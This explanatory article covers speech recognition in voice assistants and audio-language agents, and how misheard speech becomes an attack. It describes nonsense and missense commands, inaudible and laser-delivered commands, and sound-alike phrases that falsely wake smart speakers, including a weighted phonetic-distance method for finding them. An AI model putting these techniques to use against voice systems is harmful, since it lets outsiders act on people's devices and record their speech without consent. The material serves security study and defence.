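# How Ordinary Speech Can Become an Attack on Speech Recognition

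## How a voice system turns sound into an action

A voice-controlled system lets a person operate a device or an online service by speaking to it. According to Bispham's (2020) Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Security of Human-Computer Interaction by Speech*, the first commercial voice assistant, Apple's Siri, appeared in 2011, and Amazon's Alexa, Microsoft's Cortana and Google Assistant followed by 2016. People use such systems to search the web, send messages, buy things and control the lights and appliances in their homes. These systems depend on speech recognition, which converts recorded speech into text or directly into a machine's response. Sometimes this conversion fails and the machine carries out a command that nobody gave. An outsider might cause this failure on purpose.

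When a person says a voice assistant's name and then "turn on the light", they start with an intention, put it into words and turn the words into sound. The assistant reverses these steps, going from sound to words to intention, and each step can introduce its own kind of error.

### From the microphone to the wake word

A microphone turns air pressure into a stream of numbers. An iPhone produces 16,000 of them a second, according to *Hey Siri*, Apple's article on its early voice detector. The system then converts the stream into frames, each describing how much energy the sound has at different pitches over about a hundredth of a second. If "turn on the light" lasts a second and a half, it becomes 24,000 numbers and then roughly 150 frames. The format has changed little. A speech model that the chip maker NVIDIA published in September 2026 also takes 16,000 numbers a second and computes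 a frame every hundredth of a second.

Errors at this stage have physical causes, such as noise that covers the voice or distance that weakens it. The microphone can also pick up signals that people can't hear. Bispham describes experiments in which researchers sent commands at inaudible frequencies, and one in which they used a laser beam to send commands to a Google Home speaker.

The frames then go to the wake-word detector. A wake word is a word or phrase, such as "Alexa" or "Hey Google", that makes a device start processing what follows. The detector runs on the device because the alternative is to send everything said in the room to a remote server, which Garai and Samui (2025) reject in *Advances in Small-Footprint Keyword Spotting* on grounds of privacy and power. The detector has to be small because many of the devices they consider have less than two megabytes of flash memory.

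In Apple's detector, a neural network takes in about twenty frames at a time, or a fifth of a second of sound, and outputs a probability for each of about twenty classes of sound. These classes come from phonemes, the basic speech sounds of a language; English has about 44, and "light" contains three. Apple splits each phoneme of the wake phrase into a beginning, a middle and an end, and adds one class for silence and one for all other speech. A second calculation adds up the probabilities of the right sounds in the right order and produces a single score for the whole phrase at each moment. The device then compares this score with a confidence threshold, the score above which a recogniser accepts its best guess as what was said.

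Newer designs reach the same decision in other ways. Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Toward Elastic Speech Inference*, built a detector from a general speech recogniser without training it further. They ran 40 recordings of the wake word through the recogniser's first half, averaged the resulting lists of numbers, and measured how closely any new sound resembled that average. Whatever the sound, the detector fires if the similarity s is at least the threshold τ and does not fire otherwise.

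A detector can make a false acceptance, firing at a sound that was not the wake word, or a false rejection, failing to fire when someone did say it. Apple measures false acceptances per hour of listening, because background sound such as television can't be divided into a definite number of attempts, and false rejections as a share of genuine attempts. *Multichannel Keyword Spotting for Noisy Conditions* (2025) notes that moving the threshold to reduce one error increases the other. The term "false activation" is slightly wider than "false acceptance" because it also covers a device waking to speech that contains its wake word but isn't addressed to it, as when a family talks about a cousin named Alexa.

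Manufacturers add further checks after the small detector. In the iOS 17 system, which Apple describes in a later article, a larger network rechecks any sound that passes the first detector. On a personal device, another model compares the voice with phrases the owner recorded during set-up. Further models examine the entire utterance, including what follows the wake word, and can reverse the first decision. In the earlier design, the last check took place on a server. If the full recogniser there transcribed the phrase as "Hey Seriously", the server sent the phone a signal to go back to sleep.

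### Choosing among word sequences

Once the device is awake, the speech recogniser turns the frames of "turn on the light" into a string of words. Bispham describes wake-word detection as a choice between two classes and general recognition as a choice among many. A vocabulary of 20,000 words, for example, allows 160 quadrillion four-word sequences.

Write X for the sound, as a sequence of frames, and W for a candidate sequence of words. The recogniser should pick the W with the highest P(W|X), the probability of the words given the sound. Classical systems did not estimate that quantity directly. They used Bayes' rule, by which P(W|X) equals P(X|W) times P(W), divided by P(X). The sound is the same whichever candidate the system considers, so P(X) has no effect on the ranking and drops out. What remains is the classical rule of speech recognition:

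W* = argmax P(X|W) P(W)

Here "argmax" means the W that makes the product largest. *Modeling Spoken Information Queries for Virtual Assistants* (2023) gives the standard definitions of the two factors. P(X|W) is the acoustic model, which estimates how likely the sound X would be if someone had spoken the words W. P(W) is the language model, which estimates how likely the words are before the system receives any sound. Engineers train the two models separately and then combine them. To get from sounds to words, the system also needs a pronunciation dictionary that lists the phonemes of every word. In older systems, the language model was usually a table of how often a word follows the few words before it.

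Suppose the person in the kitchen has her mouth full and the final "t" of "light" barely sounds. The recogniser might compare three candidates, with these invented numbers:

| Candidate W | Acoustic model | Language model | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| turn on the lie | 0.05 | 0.000001 | 0.00000005 |
| turn on delight | 0.04 | 0.0000005 | 0.00000002 |
| turn on the light | 0.02 | 0.0001 | 0.000002 |

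On sound alone, "turn on the lie" scores two and a half times as high as the correct phrase, "turn on the light". But in this invented language model, people ask for lights a hundred times as often as they ask for lies. Multiplying each phrase's sound score by its language model probability gives "turn on the light" a product forty times as large as that of "turn on the lie", and 97% of the total for all three phrases. The system therefore picks the correct phrase even though another matches the sound better.

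The same arithmetic can turn noise into a command. If the mumbled request is replaced by a cough that fits all three candidates equally badly, at 0.00001 each, the language model alone determines the result. "Turn on the light" then gets more than 98% of the total, a higher share than it got from the real request. This happens because the rule only compares candidates with one another. P(X), the term that would have carried information about whether any of them fits well, has dropped out. The effect is usually weaker in a real recogniser, which has far more than three candidates and can include a model of noise among them. But Apple reports that its acoustic and language models sometimes "hallucinate" the wake phrase, which it attributes to how often the phrase occurs in the training data. Apple therefore runs another model on the runners-up as well as the winner, because a genuine request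 tends to leave few or no rival transcriptions, while background noise tends to leave several.

Researchers score recognisers by word error rate, which is the number of words the system replaced, left out or added, divided by the number actually spoken. If the system hears "turn on the light" as "turn on the lie", one word in four is wrong, and the error rate is 25%. In 2016 Microsoft reported a rate of 5.9% on recorded telephone conversations, which it said equalled that of professional human transcribers. Kim and colleagues give 2.76% and 5.73% for two recent open recognisers, Parakeet-TDT and Moonshine-base, on recordings of people reading books aloud, which is easier material. Word error rate doesn't measure whether a mistake changes what a command does. Hearing "turn off the light" or "turn on a light" would also give a rate of 25%, but only the first reverses the command. The rate is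 also an average over speech that wasn't meant to fool the recogniser, so a low rate is weak evidence of how the system handles sounds that someone has picked because it gets them wrong.

### From words to an action

A language-understanding component then turns the words into a structured description of what the user wants. In Bispham's account, a common format has three levels. The system identifies a general domain, such as home control or travel, then an intent within it, such as switching something on, and then fills in slots, which hold the details the intent requires. For "Turn on the light", the domain would be home control, the intent would be switch on, and the device slot would contain "light". The room slot would be empty, and the system would have to fill it from context or ask the user.

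Even a perfect transcript can produce the wrong result here. Siri once interpreted "bank", meaning a river bank, as a financial institution. Classifiers also have trouble with speech outside their purpose, because it has no correct intent for them to find. Bispham, writing in 2020 before large language models took over much of this work, described methods for detecting such speech as incomplete. She cites an estimate that misunderstanding of this sort caused more voice assistant errors than any other cause, including transcription.

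The last component, the dialogue manager, uses the intent and its slots to choose an action. In the assistants of 2020, it mostly followed handwritten rules that matched a given intent and slots to an action, such as sending an instruction to a lamp and perhaps having a synthetic voice confirm it. If the slot is wrong, such a rule will pick the wrong lamp. If the rule receives a well-formed command that no one gave, it will work as designed and turn on the light.

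### Recognisers and assistants since the classical design

Most current recognisers no longer have separate acoustic and language models. *End-to-End Speech Recognition* (Prabhavalkar, Hori and colleagues, 2023) surveys the designs that replaced them and describes these as already the dominant approach. An end-to-end recogniser is a single neural network that learns from pairs of recordings and transcripts to estimate P(W|X), the probability of the words W given the audio X, directly. It usually builds words from letters or word fragments and can do without a pronunciation dictionary.

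The main difficulty is timing, because a recording has many more frames than its transcript has letters. In one widely used solution, the network outputs either a letter or a blank at every time step. The system then merges neighbouring repeats and, after that, deletes the blanks. Over ten steps, the output "s, blank, blank, e, e, blank, e, e, blank, blank" becomes "see". Many other outputs also become "see", and the probability of "see" is the sum of all their probabilities. In this design, each step's output depends only on the sound. A later design, the transducer, also feeds the letters it has already produced back into the network, so what usually comes next in the language influences what the system writes. Parakeet-TDT is a transducer. The classical rule kept the preference for likely phrases in a separate factor, P(W), but in a transducer that preference is inside the network, where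 engineers cannot read it off directly.

In the assistant described so far, everything after the recogniser works from text. Many voice agents still work this way, but with a large language model in place of the old intent classifier. The language model uses the transcript to choose an action. A larger change is the audio-language model, a large language model that takes sound directly as input and can answer or act on it without a transcript. It acts by using tools, which are functions of other software that the model can call by writing out a name and a set of arguments. To turn on the kitchen light, it might write the name "set_light" and the arguments "kitchen" and "on".

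NVIDIA's *NemotronLabs VoiceChat* (2026) describes one such system in detail. The model listens continuously, and every 80 milliseconds it outputs a symbol on a channel reserved for tool calls. This is nearly always a filler symbol meaning "no call". When a request requires a tool, the model instead outputs a start marker, the tool's name and arguments, and an end marker. To discourage unrequested calls, the developers trained the model on a large body of synthetic conversation without tool calls, in which the correct output on this channel was always the filler. Like a wake-word detector, the model makes a yes-or-no decision about whether to act, and it does so more than twelve times a second.

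*Step-Audio 2 Technical Report* (2025) claims that its audio-language model called tools from Chinese speech about as accurately as a text model did from writing, though the developers made the test set themselves. *From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) makes a broader comparison, converting the requests in two existing text tests of tool calling into synthetic speech and giving them to seven models. On the first test, where every request needs a tool, scores fell when the requests were spoken instead of written, by between 1.8 points out of 100 for Qwen3-Omni and 4.8 for GPT-Realtime-1.5. The second test measures whether a model can tell when to call a tool and when to answer or ask a question instead. The best score was 71.9, low enough that even the top model could be taking actions no one requested. The researchers treat synthetic speech as an optimistic stand-in for real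 callers.

When speech caused a failure in that comparison, the model had often chosen the right type of call but got an argument wrong. *Heard Enough to Act* (2026) found a similar pattern in a system that starts its tool calls before the speaker has finished. Replacing the system's transcript with a correct one left tool choice at about 84% correct but raised argument accuracy from 71% to 76%. In the kitchen, this would mean that the model correctly calls the tool for switching lights but selects the bedroom light.

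Both architectures remain in use. *Audio2Tool* (2026) tests them side by side, and companies choose between them partly for speed and partly for how easily they can trace a fault. With a transcript-based assistant, an engineer can read the text that led to the action and see whether the recogniser or the language model went wrong. NVIDIA's model also produces a transcript, but it comes from a separate branch of the network and never reaches the language model. The log could therefore show "what a lovely evening" while the tool channel was switching on the light.

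## Why a misheard phrase counts as an attack surface

Suppose an assistant switches on the light every time it hears "what a lovely evening" in a particular voice. Anyone who discovers this can use the phrase to switch on the light while the owner listens and suspects nothing, since the owner would probably call it a glitch. The remark works as a command that the designers never specified. An attack surface is all the points and inputs through which an outsider can make a system do something its owner did not authorise, so it includes this remark as well as "turn on the light".

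Bispham generalises this in her 2020 thesis. She argues that malicious input to a voice system can be something people would not recognise as a command. It can also be sounds that mean something different to people, or nothing at all.

### Defining the exploitable set

Let x be a sound that reaches the microphone. Write M(x) for the command the machine takes from it, and H(x) for the meaning a listener gives it. Either can be "none", since a machine may ignore a sound and a person may hear only gibberish, or nothing. Let C be the set of consequential commands, such as unlocking a door or sending a message. The exploitable set is then

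E = {x : M(x) is in C, and H(x) ≠ M(x)}

In words, it contains every sound that the machine takes as a consequential command and a human listener does not. Some invented cases show where the boundary runs:

| Sound | H(x) | M(x) | In the set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unlock the door" | unlock the door | unlock the door | No, because the listener hears the command too |
| "What a lovely evening" | a remark about the weather | unlock the door | Yes |
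| A burst of hissing | none | unlock the door | Yes |
| "What a lovely evening" | a remark about the weather | tell the time | No, because nothing of consequence happens |

The attack surface includes commands that work as intended, such as "Unlock the door", because a stranger can shout them through a letterbox. The exploitable set contains only the additional phrases that trigger commands because the system mishears them.

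Whether a sound x is in the set depends on the machine and the listener. A software update can change M(x). H(x) varies between listeners. In Bispham's listening tests, some people picked out words of a command where others heard nothing meaningful. She compares this to a recording that circulated widely in 2018, in which some people heard "Laurel" and others "Yanny". Because x is a sound and not a phrase, "What a lovely evening" corresponds to a different x for every speaker, speed and room, and some of these may be in the set while others are not.

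### Why such sounds exist and how they reach the microphone

The definition allows the set to be empty. Bispham argues that it has members and that outsiders can use them, based on three premises: sound is hard to keep out of a room, recognisers are designed to tolerate imprecise speech, and a recogniser tends to match any sound to words in its vocabulary.

Owners have no barrier against sound comparable to a locked door or a firewall. Bispham cites a security guide that advises people who control their homes through an Amazon Echo to keep it away from doors and windows, and she mentions a case in which someone outside a house opened its door by shouting to Siri. The attacker doesn't have to be nearby. A flaw in Windows Vista allowed a malicious website to delete files on a visitor's computer by playing an audio file of spoken commands. A radio or television programme could send a command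 to many homes at once, and a television advertisement has already activated viewers' Google devices.

An attacker who controls a computer with a loudspeaker could also use it to give orders to a nearby voice assistant. Metasploit, a toolkit that security testers use to break into systems, includes a component that makes a compromised Windows computer speak a sentence aloud. Assistants can also trigger each other. *Attack and Defence Modelling for Attacks via the Speech Interface* (Bispham, Agrafiotis and Goldsmith, 2019) describes a Google Home whose spoken answer contained what a nearby Echo took for a command. The Echo's answer then prompted the Google Home, and the two continued in a loop. All of these routes require a loudspeaker or a voice within range, but sound within that range is difficult to control.

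Voice assistants have to be forgiving about what they hear, which conflicts with the standard security rule of distrusting user input. A web form that expects a date can refuse anything that isn't a date. A voice assistant that strict would be useless, because people mumble, have accents and ask for the same thing in dozens of ways. Google's guidelines for people building voice applications even recommended Grice's maxims, a philosopher's rules for cooperative conversation, which include saying only what is true. Bispham concludes that such systems have to assume that anyone speaking to them is trying to communicate something relevant. This assumption, though sensible when the speaker is the owner, is a poor one when the speaker is an attacker.

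The language model shows how this assumption can help an attacker. It helps the recogniser understand an owner's mumbled "turn on the light", but it can also correct an attacker's nonsense into a command. Once the recogniser has mistaken one meaningless word for "turn", the remaining words of the command become more probable, so the sounds that follow don't need to resemble them as closely. To use invented figures, if "light" follows "turn on the" one time in five but begins a sentence one time in ten thousand, the language model would give the same sound 2,000 times as much support as "light" after "turn on the" as at the start of a sentence.

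A sound becomes exploitable when the machine recognizes a command in it but a person does not. This is possible because speech recognizers tend to fit sounds to known words. Bispham spoke the made-up words "voo terg spron" to Google Assistant three times and got three transcripts: "bedtime song", "who text Rob" and "blue tux prom". A person could have said that the words meant nothing, or written down the syllables, but the Assistant transcribed them as real words each time. Without this tendency, forgiving design would only let in badly spoken commands, most of which a person in the room would also understand.

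The same thing can happen after transcription. Bispham built a mock banking service on Alexa that could report a balance, list transactions and pay a bill. When she said "hedgehogs" to it, the service treated the word as a request for one of these actions because it had no other options. When she added Alexa's optional fallback, which handles input that doesn't match any action well enough, the service rejected the word.

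Speech recognisers tend to fit sounds to known words, but there are many exceptions. Google Assistant indicated that it didn't understand some of Bispham's nonsense phrases. Newer recognisers are also less constrained to output known words. An end-to-end recogniser that builds its output from letters could in principle write "voo terg spron" as it sounds, and one that can output blanks could write nothing. Bispham's 2020 results can't show how often this happens, so it would need to be measured. The models that Laskar and colleagues compared in 2026 still had difficulty deciding when not to act, but they were tested on ordinary requests, so the results provide little evidence about nonsense.

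### What a confidence threshold can and cannot separate

Requiring a recogniser to be confident before it acts can filter out nonsense, but it can also block legitimate commands. Bispham illustrates this with a diagram that places both kinds of input on a line from 0 to 1, according to the confidence a recogniser might have in them. A threshold of 0.4 accepts every legitimate command but also some of the nonsense, while a threshold of 0.6 rejects all the nonsense along with some legitimate commands.

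In an invented example that reproduces the pattern, five legitimate commands score 0.42, 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.95, and five pieces of nonsense score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.48 and 0.58.

| Threshold | Legitimate commands accepted | Nonsense accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 0.5 | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| 0.6 | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

No threshold gets all ten right, because one piece of nonsense scores 0.58 and one legitimate command scores only 0.42. A perfect threshold exists only if every legitimate command scores higher than every piece of nonsense. If the scores overlap, the designer has to choose between annoying some users and admitting some attacks.

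The points in Bispham's diagram are dummy data, so the diagram explains the trade-off without measuring it. Experiments provide evidence for part of it. *Nonsense attacks on Google Assistant and missense attacks on Amazon Alexa*, a 2019 paper by the same three researchers, reports meaningless word sequences that triggered commands and that listeners could not understand. Some nonsense therefore got past whatever threshold Google was using, but the experiments don't show how many genuine requests Google would have lost by raising it. Users would barely notice a stricter threshold that rejected one more genuine request in every ten thousand, but they would soon give up on the product if it rejected one more in every ten.

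An attacker also changes which errors matter. Bispham assumes that designers choose a threshold by its results on test recordings, which means they judge it by its overall error rate. But an attacker needs only the highest-scoring nonsense. If each piece of nonsense has a one in a thousand chance of passing, that might be acceptable for accidental sounds. But someone who tries 5,000 pieces on their own device can expect about five to work, and has a better than 99% chance of finding at least one if the chances are independent. They can then play a successful one to somebody else's device.

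Bispham and colleagues describe confidence thresholds as a measure against errors that also happens to give some protection against attacks, because a threshold blocks input that differs too much from the legitimate examples used in training. Running several checks in a row, as Apple does on its wake phrase, should block more attacks with each check added, because an attack sound has to pass them all. An attack can still succeed if every check wrongly accepts the same sound.

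### Sorting attacks by what people hear

Bispham classifies attacks through sound by what a person in the room would perceive. She mainly divides them into overt attacks, which use ordinary spoken commands, and covert attacks, which use sounds that people don't recognise as commands. Two of the five covert categories are central to misheard phrases. "Nonsense" is word-like sound without meaning, and "missense" is her term for speech about something else that the machine mishears or misinterprets as a command.

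| Category | What a listener perceives | What the attack exploits, as of 2020 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain speech (overt) | The command | Open access by sound | An app plays a spoken command while the phone's owner is asleep |
| Silence (covert) | Nothing | The microphone | A command at an inaudible frequency |
| Noise (covert) | Unexplained noise | Speech recognition | A command distorted until people can't understand it |
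| Music (covert) | Music | Speech recognition | A song altered to contain a command |
| Nonsense (covert) | Meaningless word-like sounds | Speech recognition or language understanding | Made-up words that rhyme with those of a command |
| Missense (covert) | Speech about something else | Speech recognition or language understanding | A remark that the machine takes for a command |

The five covert categories divide the exploitable set by the value of H(x). Plain speech falls outside that set, but it is all an attacker needs if they can count on an empty room. Bispham and colleagues therefore say that overt attacks depend on the owner being away or distracted, while covert ones can work with the owner present. Unplugging the device before leaving home stops overt attacks but not covert attacks while the owner is home. The distinction is less clear in practice because people also miss plain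 speech. In one experiment that Bispham cites, participants listening to one of two conversations in a room failed to notice the word "gorilla" repeated in the other.

She chose human perception as the basis because she expected technical weaknesses to change and the categories of human hearing to stay the same. Later developments have supported this choice. Audio-language models lack the separate components in the table's third column, but a person listening to an attack on one would still hear silence, noise, music, nonsense or speech.

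Bispham also claims that the taxonomy is complete and that every attack belongs in exactly one category. The second claim holds only for a given listener. If a bilingual assistant mistakes a French sentence for an English command, a French speaker hears unrelated speech and someone who doesn't know French hears nonsense, as she acknowledges when discussing cross-language attacks. Attacks in which the machine mistakes one command for another, such as "turn off the heating" for "turn on the heating", are also hard to classify. They are in the exploitable set because the listener's meaning differs from the machine's, but they are hardly the unrelated speech that she calls missense.

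### Two readings of "any phrase"

The statement that any phrase could be an attack can mean that every phrase will work as an attack when someone speaks it, or that a designer cannot rule out any phrase beforehand. The second meaning could be true even if nearly every phrase turned out to be harmless.

Not every phrase works as an attack on a system that can decline to act. Bispham's mock bank was vulnerable to nearly any phrase before she added the fallback, because the service matched whatever it received to one of its actions. The ordinary Alexa was much harder to fool. Bispham tested 147 sentences that volunteers had written to trigger a command while meaning something else, and 15 succeeded, about 10%. Alexa had transcribed the main words of all 147 correctly, so the failures were not simply due to mishearing. Ordinary conversation is not written to resemble a command, so it should trigger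 one far less often.

The claim that no phrase can be ruled out in advance has better support. Designers can't reliably exclude phrases by their meaning, because the machine's decision depends on sounds, word patterns and training data. A remark about an anchor might be mistaken for a request to pay a bill, even if a person sees no connection between them. Testing every phrase is impractical. At one per second, the four-word sequences from a 20,000-word vocabulary would alone take about five billion years, before anyone tried a second voice or a made-up word.

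Test results also go out of date. Bispham retested Google Assistant six months after her first nonsense experiment and found that 16 of the 30 wake phrases and commands that had worked no longer did, while 40 commands that had failed now worked. The second figure may be too low, because she counted an earlier failure as a success only if the assistant transcribed the intended command exactly. She concludes that new training data can remove some vulnerabilities while introducing others, so an update doesn't work like a patch for an ordinary software bug.

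A phrase that fails as an attack in one recording may succeed in another, especially if someone has altered the sound. Bispham describes how researchers with full knowledge of a Mozilla recogniser altered recordings so that it transcribed them as any phrase they chose, while people still heard the original words. The attack worked only on audio files fed directly to the system. Even so, it means that if one recording of a sentence is harmless, another that sounds the same to people may not be.

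Some phrases are more dangerous than others. The attacks that succeeded tended to resemble the command, either by rhyming with it or by reusing its words. A designer can reasonably treat a phrase that resembles no command as low risk, but not as proven safe.

### When an error becomes an exploit

Most exploitable recognition errors would be of little use to anyone. An attacker needs an error that is repeatable, goes unnoticed, and triggers an action that matters, and must also be able to produce the sound that causes it.

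An attack doesn't have to work every time. If a sound works one time in ten and each attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 88% after 20 attempts. Twenty repetitions might attract attention, but an attacker can instead spread the attempts across many devices. If a broadcast reached 10,000 devices, a sound that works on 1% of them would affect about 100. The attacker must still be able to produce the sound and repeat it, which rules out an error that depends on one person's cough in one kitchen but not a clip that works through an ordinary loudspeaker.

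Even if the sound itself goes unnoticed, the device may answer aloud or the light may come on, and either could alert the owner. But the owner may not recognise this as an attack. Bispham points out that an attack using unrelated speech is plausibly deniable, because the owner can easily put the result down to the assistant's own mistake. The more often a device makes innocent errors, the more plausible that explanation becomes.

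Whether a misheard phrase does harm depends on what the assistant can do. Bispham's examples are reading out someone's calendar, posting on social media in their name and taking control of devices in their home. The first exposes private information, while the other two change something without permission. The owner also can't use the device while the attacker is occupying it.

The harm a recognition error does depends on the action it leads to. Most errors are only a nuisance, and the user can say "cancel" and try again. An attacker can ignore those and use an error that leads to a serious action. Bispham uses an example that *The Telegraph* reported in 2015, in which asking Siri to charge a phone made it dial the police. The error was accidental, but once it was public, anyone within earshot of a suitable phone could have tried it.

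The objection does hold for some systems. If an assistant can only play music and set timers, its errors will remain a nuisance however many an attacker collects. Bispham also wrote in 2020 that nobody had yet seen her two new kinds of attack, nonsense aimed at speech recognition and missense aimed at language understanding, outside the laboratory. Her argument shows that misheard phrases belong in a security assessment, but not that criminals were using them. Her missense tests on Alexa also didn't include waking the device without the owner noticing the word "Alexa", which a real attacker would have to do.

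## Everyday phrases that wake a device by mistake

An attacker usually has to wake a device before exploiting a misheard command, and ordinary speech sometimes wakes it by accident. In 2015 Vaidya and colleagues reported that Google's assistant on a smartphone mistook "cocaine noodles" for "OK Google". They also described how someone could use the mistake to send a text, call a number or open a website. Schönherr, Golla and colleagues recount the case in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?* (2020), a study of false activations on 11 smart speakers.

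### Why the detector misfires

"OK Google" has eight phonemes, and "cocaine noodles" contains six of them in the same order. "Cocaine" contains all of "OK", and "noodles" has the same vowels and "l" as "Google", with an "n" and a "d" in place of the two g's. A person hears two familiar words and never considers "OK Google". A small detector such as Apple's early one puts all other speech in a single class, so it can't compare the wake phrase with "noodles" as a separate word.

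Schönherr and colleagues gained access to the software of a first-generation Amazon Echo to see how it detected its wake word. The model for the wake word "Computer" took up less than two megabytes, and detection used about half of a slow processor's time. The detector gave each sound a score between 0 and 1. A score above 0.57 woke the device, while one between 0.1 and 0.57 counted as a near miss and the Echo uploaded nothing. When the device was playing music or in a call, the threshold fell to 0.43, presumably so that the owner could still interrupt it. A phrase that scored 0.5 would therefore wake the Echo only at those times.

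Once the Echo woke, it started sending sound to Amazon's server for a second check, like the one in Apple's early design. Schönherr and colleagues found that Google and Microsoft used such checks too. If the server didn't detect the wake word, it stopped the upload within a second or two. By then the Echo had already sent at least one or two seconds of sound, including about half a second from before the supposed wake word. If the server also mistook the sound for the wake word, the upload could easily last ten seconds or more.

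An Echo set to the wake word "Amazon" can wake when a newsreader mentions fires in the Amazon rainforest. The device has recognized the word correctly, so better sound matching would not prevent this kind of false activation. The device would have to determine whether the speaker was addressing it.

### Measuring false activations

Schönherr and colleagues put 11 smart speakers in a soundproof chamber, about a metre from a loudspeaker, and fixed a light sensor over each one's activity light. They played 24-hour samples of television series, news broadcasts and speech recordings twice each. Whenever a device lit up, they replayed the surrounding ten seconds of audio ten times to confirm that it could wake the device. Two people then checked whether anyone had spoken the wake word or a closely related word, such as "Alexander".

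The table gives their results for the English wake words over 13 days of audio. The hourly rates are the number of sound-alikes divided by 312 hours. Playing the audio once would probably produce fewer, since the team searched each recording twice.

| Wake word | Sound-alikes that woke the device | Activations by the real word | Sound-alikes per hour of audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexa | 100 | 6 | 0.32 |
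| Computer | 80 | 43 | 0.26 |
| Echo | 43 | 9 | 0.14 |
| Amazon | 67 | 67 | 0.21 |
| OK Google / Hey Google | 23 | 0 | 0.07 |
| Hey Siri | 9 | 2 | 0.03 |
| Cortana / Hey Cortana | 198 | 0 | 0.63 |

When the wake word was "Amazon", the word itself caused as many accidental activations as sound-alikes did. Almost all of the activations caused by the word itself came from the news, which referred to the company 49 times and to the rainforest fires 13 times. This was much less of a problem with the wake word "Alexa", because people rarely say it except to address the device.

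Many of the sound-alikes were ordinary phrases, such as "a lesson" for "Alexa", "commuter" for "Computer" and "a city" for "Hey Siri". Others were names that were probably rare or absent in the training data, such as "Montana", which woke Cortana. Six hours of environmental noise did not wake any of the devices, although a car horn in *The Simpsons* woke Alexa.

The day of recordings from real dinner parties, which sound more like a living room than television does, woke Alexa once and Cortana once, far below their rates on the other material. But it woke the Google speaker seven times and the "Amazon" device ten times. Schönherr and colleagues attribute the lower overall number to the smaller amount of speech in these recordings. The rate per hour of television is therefore not a reliable estimate of the rate per hour at home, and could be too high or too low.

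The check on the server caught about half of the sound-alikes, though the share varied by wake word. Cortana had the worst detector in the test, but Microsoft's check caught all but 8 of its 197 sound-alikes, so most of these mistakes ended quickly.

In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun and colleagues (2020) ran a similar experiment with dialogue from 12 television series. They played 134 hours of it, or more than a million words, to smart speakers in a cabinet while a camera filmed the activity lights. They did this twice in the United States and twice in Britain. They excluded any activation that occurred within 20 seconds of the exact wake word appearing in the subtitles.

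The study's best-known figure, 0.95 false activations per hour, comes from one device, a second-generation Echo Dot with the wake word "Echo", during one series, *Riverdale*. Over all 134 hours of audio, the same device had 53 distinct false activations in the two American rounds combined, or about 0.4 per hour. Microsoft's Cortana had 54 and Apple's HomePod had 51.

The HomePod's result is hard to reconcile with the other study's. It had about 0.38 false activations per hour here, compared with 0.03 in the table. Different programmes and software versions may explain some of the gap, but the two teams also counted differently. Schönherr and colleagues kept only activations they could reproduce, which is closer to what an attacker could use. Dubois and colleagues counted anything that lit up the device even once, which better reflects how often a household would experience a false activation.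 Neither study is a sound basis for ranking manufacturers.

### How often the mistakes repeat and how long they last

To find out how often a mistake repeats, Dubois and colleagues played the relevant dialogue ten more times to most of their devices. Most false activations appeared in less than a quarter of all rounds, but 20.7% of those on the Google Home Mini and 17.7% on the HomePod appeared in more than three-quarters. Schönherr and colleagues report that around 75% of the triggers for Amazon and Google devices worked at least four times out of ten. Their figure is probably higher because they had already discarded the triggers that never worked again.

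The same recording can produce different results because the microphone never receives exactly the same signal twice. Slight noise alters the sound, and the device may divide it into frames at slightly different points. These differences matter most when a sound scores close to the threshold. If the threshold is 0.57, a sound that scores 0.56 on the first playing and 0.58 on the second will wake the device only on the second.

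A phrase that repeatedly wakes a device may do so only in a particular recording. Dubois and colleagues list dialogue that woke devices at least three times, including "I care about", mistaken for "Alexa", "head coach", mistaken for "Echo", and "life goes on", mistaken for "Amazon". But in many cases they could not wake the device by reading the subtitles aloud. They conclude that the actor's voice and accent, the background music and the acoustics of the test all contributed. An attacker would therefore do better to play the original clip than to say the words.

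Most of the false activations were short. The activity light stayed on for a median of four seconds or less on every device, but one activation in ten lasted at least ten seconds on the HomePod and at least nine on the Google Home Mini. Amazon and Google let users see a log of their recordings, and these logs included nearly every false activation the camera had caught on the two companies' devices. So those devices had usually sent the sound to the company.

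The subtitles contained the real wake word, "computer", 60 times, but it woke the device only 12 times. Dubois and colleagues take this as a sign that Amazon was trying to make the device ignore the word when people used it in passing. But the detector may instead have missed the word in fast or noisy dialogue, and the results fit either explanation.

### Searching for near-matches

Waiting for television to wake a device is a slow way to find sound-alikes. Schönherr and colleagues also looked for them systematically, by calculating how far the phonemes of a word or phrase are from those of the wake word:

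L = (s·S + d·D + i·I) / N

Here S, D and I are the numbers of phonemes substituted, deleted and inserted to turn the wake word into the other phrase, and N is the number of phonemes in the wake word. The weights s, d and i reflect how much each kind of change affects recognition. The team tuned them on phrases that had woken devices and got 1.46, 1.30 and 0.24.

"Alexa" has six phonemes. "A Lexus" has the same six plus a final "s", so its distance from "Alexa" is 0.24/6, or 0.04. "A lesson" lacks the "k" sound and adds an "n", so its distance is (1.30 + 0.24)/6, or about 0.26. An extra sound adds very little to the distance, which makes sense if the detector mainly checks that the wake word's sounds are present. The full version of the measure also weights individual phonemes separately.

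In the main test of this measure, the team had ten synthetic voices speak each of 50,000 English words. Of the 100 words closest to "Computer", 32 woke the device in at least one voice, as did 24 of the 100 closest to "Alexa". The team then searched transcripts of the dinner parties and found phrases such as "fresh parmesan", which woke the "Amazon" device, and "my cereal", which woke Siri. Longer wake phrases generally had fewer sound-alikes. But "Echo" had fewer than "Hey Cortana" despite being much shorter, so the number of common words that resemble the phrase also matters.

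Phonetic distance explains only some of the mistakes. The 50,000 words produced 826 triggers, but the team could find weights that placed the word among the 500 closest to the wake word for only 255 of them. *LeakyPick* (2020) also found that an Echo Dot reliably responded to 89 words other than "Alexa", 52 of which were three or more changes away from the wake word in a simplified phonetic spelling. A manufacturer that tested only obvious sound-alikes would miss many of the words that wake its device.

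*FakeWake* (2021) describes a program that generated 965 near-matches for eight smart speakers. The researchers analysed which sounds led to a false acceptance, and for "Alexa" the decisive one was the "ks" in the middle. "A Lexus" contains that sound, but "a lesson" doesn't and still woke the Echo in the other study, so the "ks" can't be necessary. The researchers also retrained detectors on the near-matches, and the new versions resisted these words without losing accuracy on the original data. This suggests that some of the mistakes come from gaps in training and not from the size of the model.

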